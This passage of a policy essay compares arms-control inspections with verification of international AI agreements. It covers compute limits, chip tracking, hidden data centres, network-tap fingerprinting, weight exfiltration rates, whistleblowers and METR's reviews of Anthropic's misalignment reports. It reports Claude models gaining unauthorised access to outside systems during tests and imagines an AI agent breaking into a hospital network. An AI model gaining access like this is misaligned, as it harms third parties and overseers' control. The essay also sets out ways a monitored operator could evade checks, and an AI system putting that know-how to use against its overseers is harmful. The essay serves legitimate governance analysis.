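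Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). The heaviest punishment was American air strikes in 2017 and 2018, and chemical attacks continued between the two rounds of strikes.

Inspectors found Syria's hidden chemical weapons only after rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government had promised to cooperate. In May 2026 an OPCW team uncovered undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, its first such work since 2014. Assad's government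 had therefore kept weapons for more than a decade despite inspections. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warns that other leftover stocks could fall into the wrong hands.

Russia is harder for inspectors to hold to account because it has a veto on the UN Security Council. OPCW experts confirmed that someone had used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. They did not have a mandate to name the perpetrator in either case.

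Ukraine and its allies also accuse Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin and riot control gas to drive soldiers out of trenches, which Russia denies. In October 2023 seven governments, later joined by five more, formally asked Russia for an explanation under the convention. Russia answered by accusing Ukraine, and a year later the OPCW had taken no further action, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank (FDD 2024).

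Ukraine invited OPCW experts in July 2024, the Arms Control Association reported. During a later visit, Ukrainian officials gave them a grenade containing CS, a tear gas. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* points out that the resulting findings don't establish whether anyone used it as a weapon or who was responsible.

The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions. Russia has also lost its seat on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to regain a seat, winning 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. These are real diplomatic penalties, but small ones for a government already fighting a major war under heavy sanctions.

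### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

On paper, the challenge inspection is much stronger than anything governments have tried against Syria or Russia. The accused state cannot refuse it, and only a three-fourths majority of the Executive Council can block the request, as Völkerrechtsblog's *No chemical or any other weapons of mass destruction were developed* explains. That majority is 31 of 41 members, far more than Russia could expect to win over. Yet Üzümcü wrote in 2024 that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, and the head of the OPCW has no authority to request one.

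A government that requests an inspection of another state has to accuse it publicly, and may have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site. The inspection may also clear a guilty state, because the inspected government can delay entry for several days and cover sensitive equipment. Suppose the accuser is 80% sure of guilt, and an inspection of a guilty state finds evidence half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think guilt 67% likely, but other governments may treat the matter as closed. Requests for clarification and visits by invitation are safer, but they reveal less.

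Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator is backed by a great power. Their 2026 analysis from Uppsala University is based on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They want any future AI inspectorate to start such inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

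This explanation fits Syria, which Russia protected, and would presumably also apply to a great power itself. But the OPCW's challenge inspection has never been used, so its record cannot show that states without patrons are treated differently. The database mainly describes what treaties provide for, so it is much better evidence about treaty design than about why governments hold back from inspections.

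In 1993, the head of the IAEA requested a special inspection of two waste sites in North Korea, so no government had to make an accusation. North Korea refused, and the agency could only refer the matter to the Security Council. An automatic trigger would get around governments' reluctance to accuse, but inspectors would still need access, and someone would still have to act if they did not get it.

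### A treaty with no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Wasil and colleagues attribute the programme's exposure to defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a suspicious government could consult the Soviet Union or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Independent scientists confirmed the laboratory leak only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

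Detection did not bring public punishment either. After the 1989 defection, Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private, because they did not want to endanger his reforms or the nuclear talks. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet government treated its missile treaties differently. It broke some of their terms, for example by building a banned radar at Krasnoyarsk that American satellites found in 1983, but it never secretly built up a missile force far above the limits. Both cases involve the same government, so the difference is some evidence that monitoring deters violations. However, missiles are easier to monitor, and Soviet leaders may have valued the missile treaties more.

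Inspectors might not have stopped the biological programme. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). An inspector who found one in a vaccine factory would have learned very little. Governments later negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets.

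### How many inspections are enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty the government would accept and how much spying it feared inspectors would do, rather than the science.

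Suppose the Soviet Union had ten suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would have a 30% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have a 70% chance. With 100 suspicious tremors, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Better seismology could therefore have made three inspections more effective than seven had been before, by reducing the number of suspicious tremors.

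Scientists could narrow the list of tremors, but they could not determine whether a 30% chance of catching a test was enough to deter one. In the inspection game, a 30% chance deters a government only if the harm from being caught is more than about 2.3 times the benefit of the test. At 70%, the harm needs to be only about 0.43 times the benefit. Choosing between 30% and 70% requires judging how much the Soviet leaders wanted to test and how much they feared exposure.

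Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always point to a cleverer way of cheating. For instance, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work in principle, but experts disagreed about whether anyone could build a suitable cavity and keep the work secret. Daley describes how critics made the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and treated any remaining doubt as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the risk of being caught.

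The treaty the two countries signed later in 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where they could detect violations without inspectors. It left underground testing legal, and both governments continued it for decades. A ban that included underground tests and allowed three inspections might have let a few secret tests go undetected, but the treaty they signed put no limit on the number of underground tests.

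### Why deterred cheating leaves no trace

Known violations are a poor measure of deterrence because a government that considers cheating and decides against it leaves nothing for inspectors to find. Suppose 100 states accept inspections and inspectors catch one of them cheating. The public record would be the same whether inspections had deterred nine other states or no other state had ever wanted to cheat.

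The record would also look the same if some states had cheated and never been caught. Baker gives reasons to think this has rarely happened with nuclear weapons. Governments that build a bomb usually want rivals to know, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons apply less well to an unfinished programme or to a weapon meant for surprise.

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to, but finds no state that tried to take enough nuclear material for a bomb from a site under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Iraq's crash programme came closest. Most of the seven relied on secret facilities, which suggests that inspecting declared sites deterred cheating there but pushed it elsewhere, much as observers did with fraud in Ghana. However, some of these states may have had no suitable material at their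 declared sites.

Baker also finds no known case of a state building a secret plant to make bomb material while under an Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but the protocol is voluntary, and a government planning such a plant would have good reason not to accept it. Iran, the one state known to have pursued a weapons programme under the protocol, carried out undeclared work, which inspectors discovered from uranium particles at three sites.

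After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American-led investigators questioned Saddam Hussein's officials and read their files. They concluded that he had put off rebuilding his weapons programmes because he wanted UN sanctions to end first. This is unusually direct evidence of deterrence, but it comes from a defeated country under years of sanctions and exceptionally intrusive inspections.

### Inspection without a third party

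The United States and the Soviet Union checked their missile treaties themselves, without an outside inspectorate. They relied on satellites at first, partly because Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. They began inspecting each other under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. About thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

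Later treaties on long-range missiles allowed a fixed number of inspections each year, in which inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles at declared bases. The two countries relied on satellites and spies to find undeclared ones. They could share the locations of their nuclear forces because each had enough weapons to retaliate no matter what the other learned.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, while treaties with many members use an international institution 47% of the time. Mutual inspection is manageable between two parties, but each of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention would have to inspect all the others or trust someone else to do it. All ten clauses in the data that protect a state's own satellites and sensors from interference are in two-party treaties.

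The record of two-party inspections is good. Across the three treaties with extensive inspections, Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation, the American accusation in 2014 that Russia had tested a banned missile. The United States had apparently detected the tests with its own intelligence. Russia denied the accusation, the dispute lasted for years, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. An independent inspectorate could have helped convince other countries of who was right, but it could not have given the United States a better response, since Washington already believed its own evidence.

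Two great powers with good intelligence and the means to retaliate may be able to detect cheating without a third party, but they may still need one to convince allies or to check compliance without passing secrets to a rival. Weaker states need a third party more because they have few satellites and few ways to punish a violator on their own.

Mutual inspection also depends on the relationship between the two governments. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022. The following year it suspended the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could inspect the other's bases to check, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An outside inspectorate might have lasted longer, as the IAEA did in Iran after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement, but only if Russia had continued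 to let the inspectors in.

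## Technical studies of what AI monitors could detect

A mission checking an AI agreement would mostly have to detect computations, rather than count missiles or weigh uranium as arms inspectors do. A limit on training compute is the easiest rule to check, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. For example, the United States and China could promise to notify each other before anyone on their territory trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and ways to check them. Four of the eight set a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest is in a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of an agreement that the United States and China would lead.

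Researchers often measure computing power in units of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations. The table shows how long a secret run would last with different numbers of chips.

| H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
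| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A government could break the rule by understating a run it had declared, hiding a run in a data centre the monitors knew about, or using a data centre they did not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, sets out six layers of checks to detect all three: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to catch a violation on its own, so the government would have to defeat all six.

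Few of the technical checks exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that most of the methods they catalogued needed years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. The table gives the state of each method.

| Check | What it could reveal | Access needed | Readiness |
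|---|---|---|---|
| Recording new chips at the factory | Chips that go missing | Chipmakers and buyers | Feasible now, but no international system exists |
| Locating chips by signal timing | Chips that have moved | Software or an extra processor on each chip | Basic versions within about a year |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | None | Works now |
| Electricity records | Sites with heavy, constant demand | Power companies | Works now for large sites |
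| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Added, missing or altered chips | Entry to data centres | Could start almost at once |
| Network taps | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Devices on its cables | Designed, not built |
| Power meters and repeated calculations | Unexplained use of chips | Sensors and a jointly trusted facility | Proposed, with unsolved problems |
| Security features in chips | Which software ran | Chips that both sides trust | On sale, but probably hackable |
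| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Private contact with staff | Could start now, with unknown reliability |

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods. Roughly, oversight means inspections and interviews, proof means cryptographic records, and infrastructure means monitoring devices. The paper treats the three as complementary, and most serious proposals combine them.

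### Following the chips

TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Monitors at the factories could record each new chip and later visit a random sample to confirm that the chips are still where their owners say. They would also need access to SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips, because the plants are too large and complex.

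The chips already in use are harder to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A government that controlled a tenth of that number and had somewhere to house them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

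Monitors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds of the signal must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers together can narrow the area. However, a government that extracted the key could use it to reply from a machine elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes in its *Summary* that manufacturers did not design current chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker.

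The United States could try these methods through its export controls, without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and selects those that the United States could introduce in about a year. It suggests that accredited outside auditors could do some of the checking, and that similar methods could later help monitor an international agreement. But an exporter can press customers to accept the checks by refusing to sell to those who don't, which would not work on a treaty partner that makes its own chips.

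### Finding a hidden data centre

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and must remove the same amount of heat. It needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels have, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten use this analysis to put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100s, but stress that the estimate rests on a single piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

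Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites than large ones. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same steady demand. A container of 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. A government can also order utilities to falsify their records, or bypass the utilities by using its own power plant.

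These limits apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. A government could hide one underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. According to the first table, sites of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in one to ten months.

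A developer could also spread training across smaller sites. Twenty data centres with 1,000 chips each would need about five months if they trained as efficiently as a single site. They would probably be slower, because chips in different places exchange data more slowly, but methods for distributed training are improving. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding buildings, and warn that monitors may have to cover fairly small data centres.

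### Checking a data centre that the monitors know about

Inspectors in a declared data centre could start by counting its chips, looking for signs of tampering, and installing cameras so that nobody could move chips out unseen. These steps need no new technology and would show how much training the site could do, but finding out what training it actually did is harder.

One approach is for monitors to look for secret runs by accounting for how a data centre's chips are used. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. A secret run of 10^26 operations would use 2.9 million of them, or 8%, so monitors would need to account for more than 92% of the chip-days to rule one out. With a limit of 10^25 operations, they would need to account for more than 99%. Baker and colleagues expect power meters and other outside sensors to have significant margins of error, so these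 might be accurate enough for the higher limit but probably not for the lower.

Monitors could check the operator's account by repeating a random part of the declared work on their own computers and comparing the results. Small variations between runs make exact matches difficult, and an operator may be able to forge records of work it never did. Monitors could also prevent large training runs by limiting how fast chips communicate. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only very slowly with anything else. Inspectors could enforce this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code, but the limit would no longer prevent large training runs if someone learned to train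 models with much less communication.

Repeating a calculation normally requires the model and the data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains that with cryptography, one party can run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without showing the data. The same idea appears in Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a centre at Tsinghua University in China.

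A recent design shows what this would involve in practice. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The device removes or randomises the parts of each message where the operator could hide a signal, such as its exact timing.
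2. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hash to the monitor.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the monitor receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking.
4. The operator stores the data. Later the monitor picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers repeat the work and report whether it complied.

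The sampling requires relatively few checks. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself. It works only if inspectors also make sure that the building has no other cable or transmitter and that nobody carries out a disk. It does nothing about data centres that the monitors have not found. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar scheme that relies mainly on network taps and isolated checking facilities. Its backup plan is mathematical proofs, which need no such facilities but are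 not yet mature.

Security features inside the chips could be more precise, because the chip itself would certify which program it had run. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model without exposing confidential information. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified security component made by Intel, and manufacturers generally cannot repair flaws in hardware after selling it. Replacing four million H100s at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars.

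Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. This assumes a serious effort, which has hardly begun, to build special monitoring hardware for the data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, explains that tool developers still need governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

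### What the staff know

A secret AI project needs staff, who might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26%. A government running a secret project would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, so the real chance could be lower still.

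Monitors could make whistleblowing more likely by meeting staff regularly in private, since seeking out a foreign inspector is much riskier than attending a routine appointment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering whistleblowers rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. The rewards are modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

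Interviews might also expose people who intend to reveal nothing, because groups struggle to keep a false story consistent. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

Whistleblowers and interviews are the checks governments could introduce most quickly, but they may become less useful as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. A project with ten people and thousands of AI agents has only ten potential whistleblowers besides the builders and electricians. Baker and colleagues mention the idea of requiring AI agents to report violations themselves, though the people running a secret project could remove that behaviour.

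### An inspectorate that acts on anomalies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala want inspections to start without an accusation. They propose a new organisation with a permanent monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of rented computing, along with any data companies volunteered. A sufficiently unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. Inspectors would also visit the largest facilities routinely, and could go elsewhere at a member state's request.

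An automatic trigger would produce false alarms. If the network monitored 1,000 large data centres and wrongly flagged 5% of them each year, inspectors would make 50 unnecessary visits a year. If it monitored 20,000 smaller sites with the same error rate, they would make 1,000. The trigger would also have to be partly secret, since a government that knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the methods so that everyone can test them, and keeping others confidential.

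Some anomalies would not justify a visit. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps, from asking for an explanation to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the chips in question and partial penalties. A gradual response gives an innocent operator time to explain a faulty meter, but a guilty operator could use that time to finish a run, which would take a month on 100,000 chips.

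Staffing would be difficult as well. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that international arms inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would also have to keep revising its procedures, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

Instead of relying on an outside body, the United States and China could check each other, as the nuclear powers did. Baker and colleagues accept that an outside body is easier to trust with secrets, but point out that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

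### Small experiments, copied models and military decisions

A fixed limit on compute becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and lower limits are harder to enforce. They could instead try to restrict the research that improves the algorithms. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

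Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers would eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Scher lists 28 ways to monitor AI research. They include software that scans a company's code for banned work and resident auditors in AI companies, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative. A law would probably deter companies and most academics, but a government running a secret programme would exempt its own researchers.

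Copied models are even harder to monitor. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights at two bytes each fit on a portable drive, taking up 2 terabytes. Anyone with a copy can use the model without repeating the training, so monitors have to stop the weights from leaving the building. Limits on outgoing data help a great deal, because leaking 2 terabytes would take 23 days at a megabyte a second but 63 years at a kilobyte a second. Scher and Thiergart see tight security in a small number of data centres as one promising way to keep track of a model. This would not work if the developer had already published the weights.

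These checks would mostly miss military AI, because the software that helps a drone choose a target can run on a small computer inside the drone. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about data centres but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that current AI commitments rely on states checking themselves, and proposes monitoring the compute used to develop military AI. Such monitoring could help enforce a limit on the size of military models, but it would not show whether a person or the software decides to fire.

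Verifying a promise that humans will decide on strikes would require evidence from inside the chain of command. Dong describes records that would show which model ran, what it did, and whether anyone had later tampered with them. A military could keep a similar log of strikes, send a monitor the hash of each entry as the strike happens, and later open a random sample of entries in a sealed facility. The log could show how long each approval took, but not how carefully the officer considered it, and the monitor would still need to know that the log included every strike. No armed force has offered anything similar.

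### What outside reviewers see today

Some AI companies already let outsiders examine their internal work, which gives a practical idea of what a monitor could learn. The best-known reviewer is METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their operators' wishes.

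In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known.

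For the October review, the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, not the underlying records, so they could judge the company's reasoning but could not look for evidence it had missed or omitted. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften criticism in advance, and readers cannot tell whether that has happened.

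Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their findings (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It also gave them company computers and office space. They resemble the resident auditors Scher proposes, except that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

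Greater access did not let METR publish more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take such conclusions largely on trust, as a government would if a third party told it only whether its rival was complying.

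Outside review can also bring to light incidents that a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, had overlooked a group of tests. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

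A government that relied on the company's first report would have passed on an incomplete account without lying. The US-China incident channel could often have this problem. Anthropic was not trying to hide the fourth incident, so the METR case is better evidence that outside review improves detection than that it deters anyone.

Companies could also check each other. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (2026). *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN scientific advisers, argues that companies' reports about themselves cannot replace outside oversight.

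Reviewers depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safe it is for employees to do so. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

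Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company can legitimately restrict what information employees share outside it, but it could also use the same rules to punish someone for telling a reviewer too much. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An agreement that relied on staff interviews would have to specify in advance what employees may tell a monitor and protect them when they share it.

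## Where the comparison between ceasefires and AI holds and fails

Monitors could probably find a large training run and learn much from records and staff. The evidence on whether that would change a government's behaviour comes from ceasefires, elections and arms treaties, so its relevance depends on how closely AI agreements resemble them. Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can reuse arms control's ways of thinking about access and evidence. But some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could win, and governments may not believe that about AI.

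### Whether anyone notices a violation

An army knows at once when it comes under fire, so observers on a ceasefire line mainly establish who started the shooting. Fortna's finding that monitored ceasefires last longer is therefore little evidence of whether monitors can uncover secrets. When a government trains an AI model beyond an agreed limit, there is no immediate damage and perhaps nobody outside the project knows, so an AI mission would have to discover the violation as well as explain it.

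Ceasefire agreements also contain promises that are easy to break secretly, as UNITA did when it hid weapons in Angola. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and the buildings and power to run them. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* that if monitors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement begins. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as limits are lowered. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which is far too small for a satellite to find.

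Some AI incidents resemble ceasefire violations. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network in another country, the hospital may soon know that something is wrong but not who is responsible. A neutral investigator could then do much the same job as a ceasefire observer. The comparison fails for an incident that stays inside one company, because there is no victim abroad to complain.

### Who could punish the violator

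Most missions monitor parties weaker than the governments backing the mission. The United States could threaten Egypt's military aid, and Mozambique's neighbours could tell Dhlakama that they would not accept a boycott. Nobody has that kind of power over the United States or China, and each can veto Security Council sanctions against itself.

But the two countries can punish each other. The United States could tighten its chip controls, and either country could resume training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. START had no outside enforcer, and the United States and Russia replaced it with new agreements even after the Soviet Union collapsed. When Russia suspended the last of these, New START, it alleged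 that the United States was not complying. An independent inspectorate could have checked that claim.

Rivals that can retaliate themselves may still want a third-party monitor because other countries control things they need. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, it might ask the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing the chipmaking machines it has sold to China. A finding by independent inspectors would make it easier for the Dutch to agree. The same finding against the United States would probably hurt it less, since fewer countries could withhold something it needs. China itself could, by restricting supplies of rare earth metals, most of which it refines.

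Trachtenberg (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties despite their opposing aims. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals can disagree about everything and still gain from an agreement because it saves them the cost of arming.

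Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments do not need to agree about surveillance, censorship or military power, only that neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system or from a catastrophic biological attack. I expect Trachtenberg's objection to matter most for a pause, because a pause freezes the current ranking, which gives whichever country is behind a reason to resent it.

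### How quickly a lead becomes decisive

The Security Council can take weeks to discuss a report on a ceasefire. That delay is often tolerable because a border skirmish rarely decides a war. A secret advance in AI might be decisive before anyone had discussed a report on it.

The rival in Gan's main example needs a year of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, but closer rivals need much less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were equally advanced, any secret progress would immediately put the cheater ahead. Deterrence would then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed development.

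| Lead that would be decisive | How long a pause between equals could hold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It could not begin |
| 9 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 12.4 months |
| 18 months | 22.8 months |

Slow responses shorten these periods further. In the main example, a one-month delay cuts the life of the agreement from almost 19 months to about 15, and a two-month delay to 11. By the same calculation, a three-month delay would cut it to about seven. METR's October review of Anthropic covered the company's models as of July, so a three-month lag is not unusual for careful outside work.

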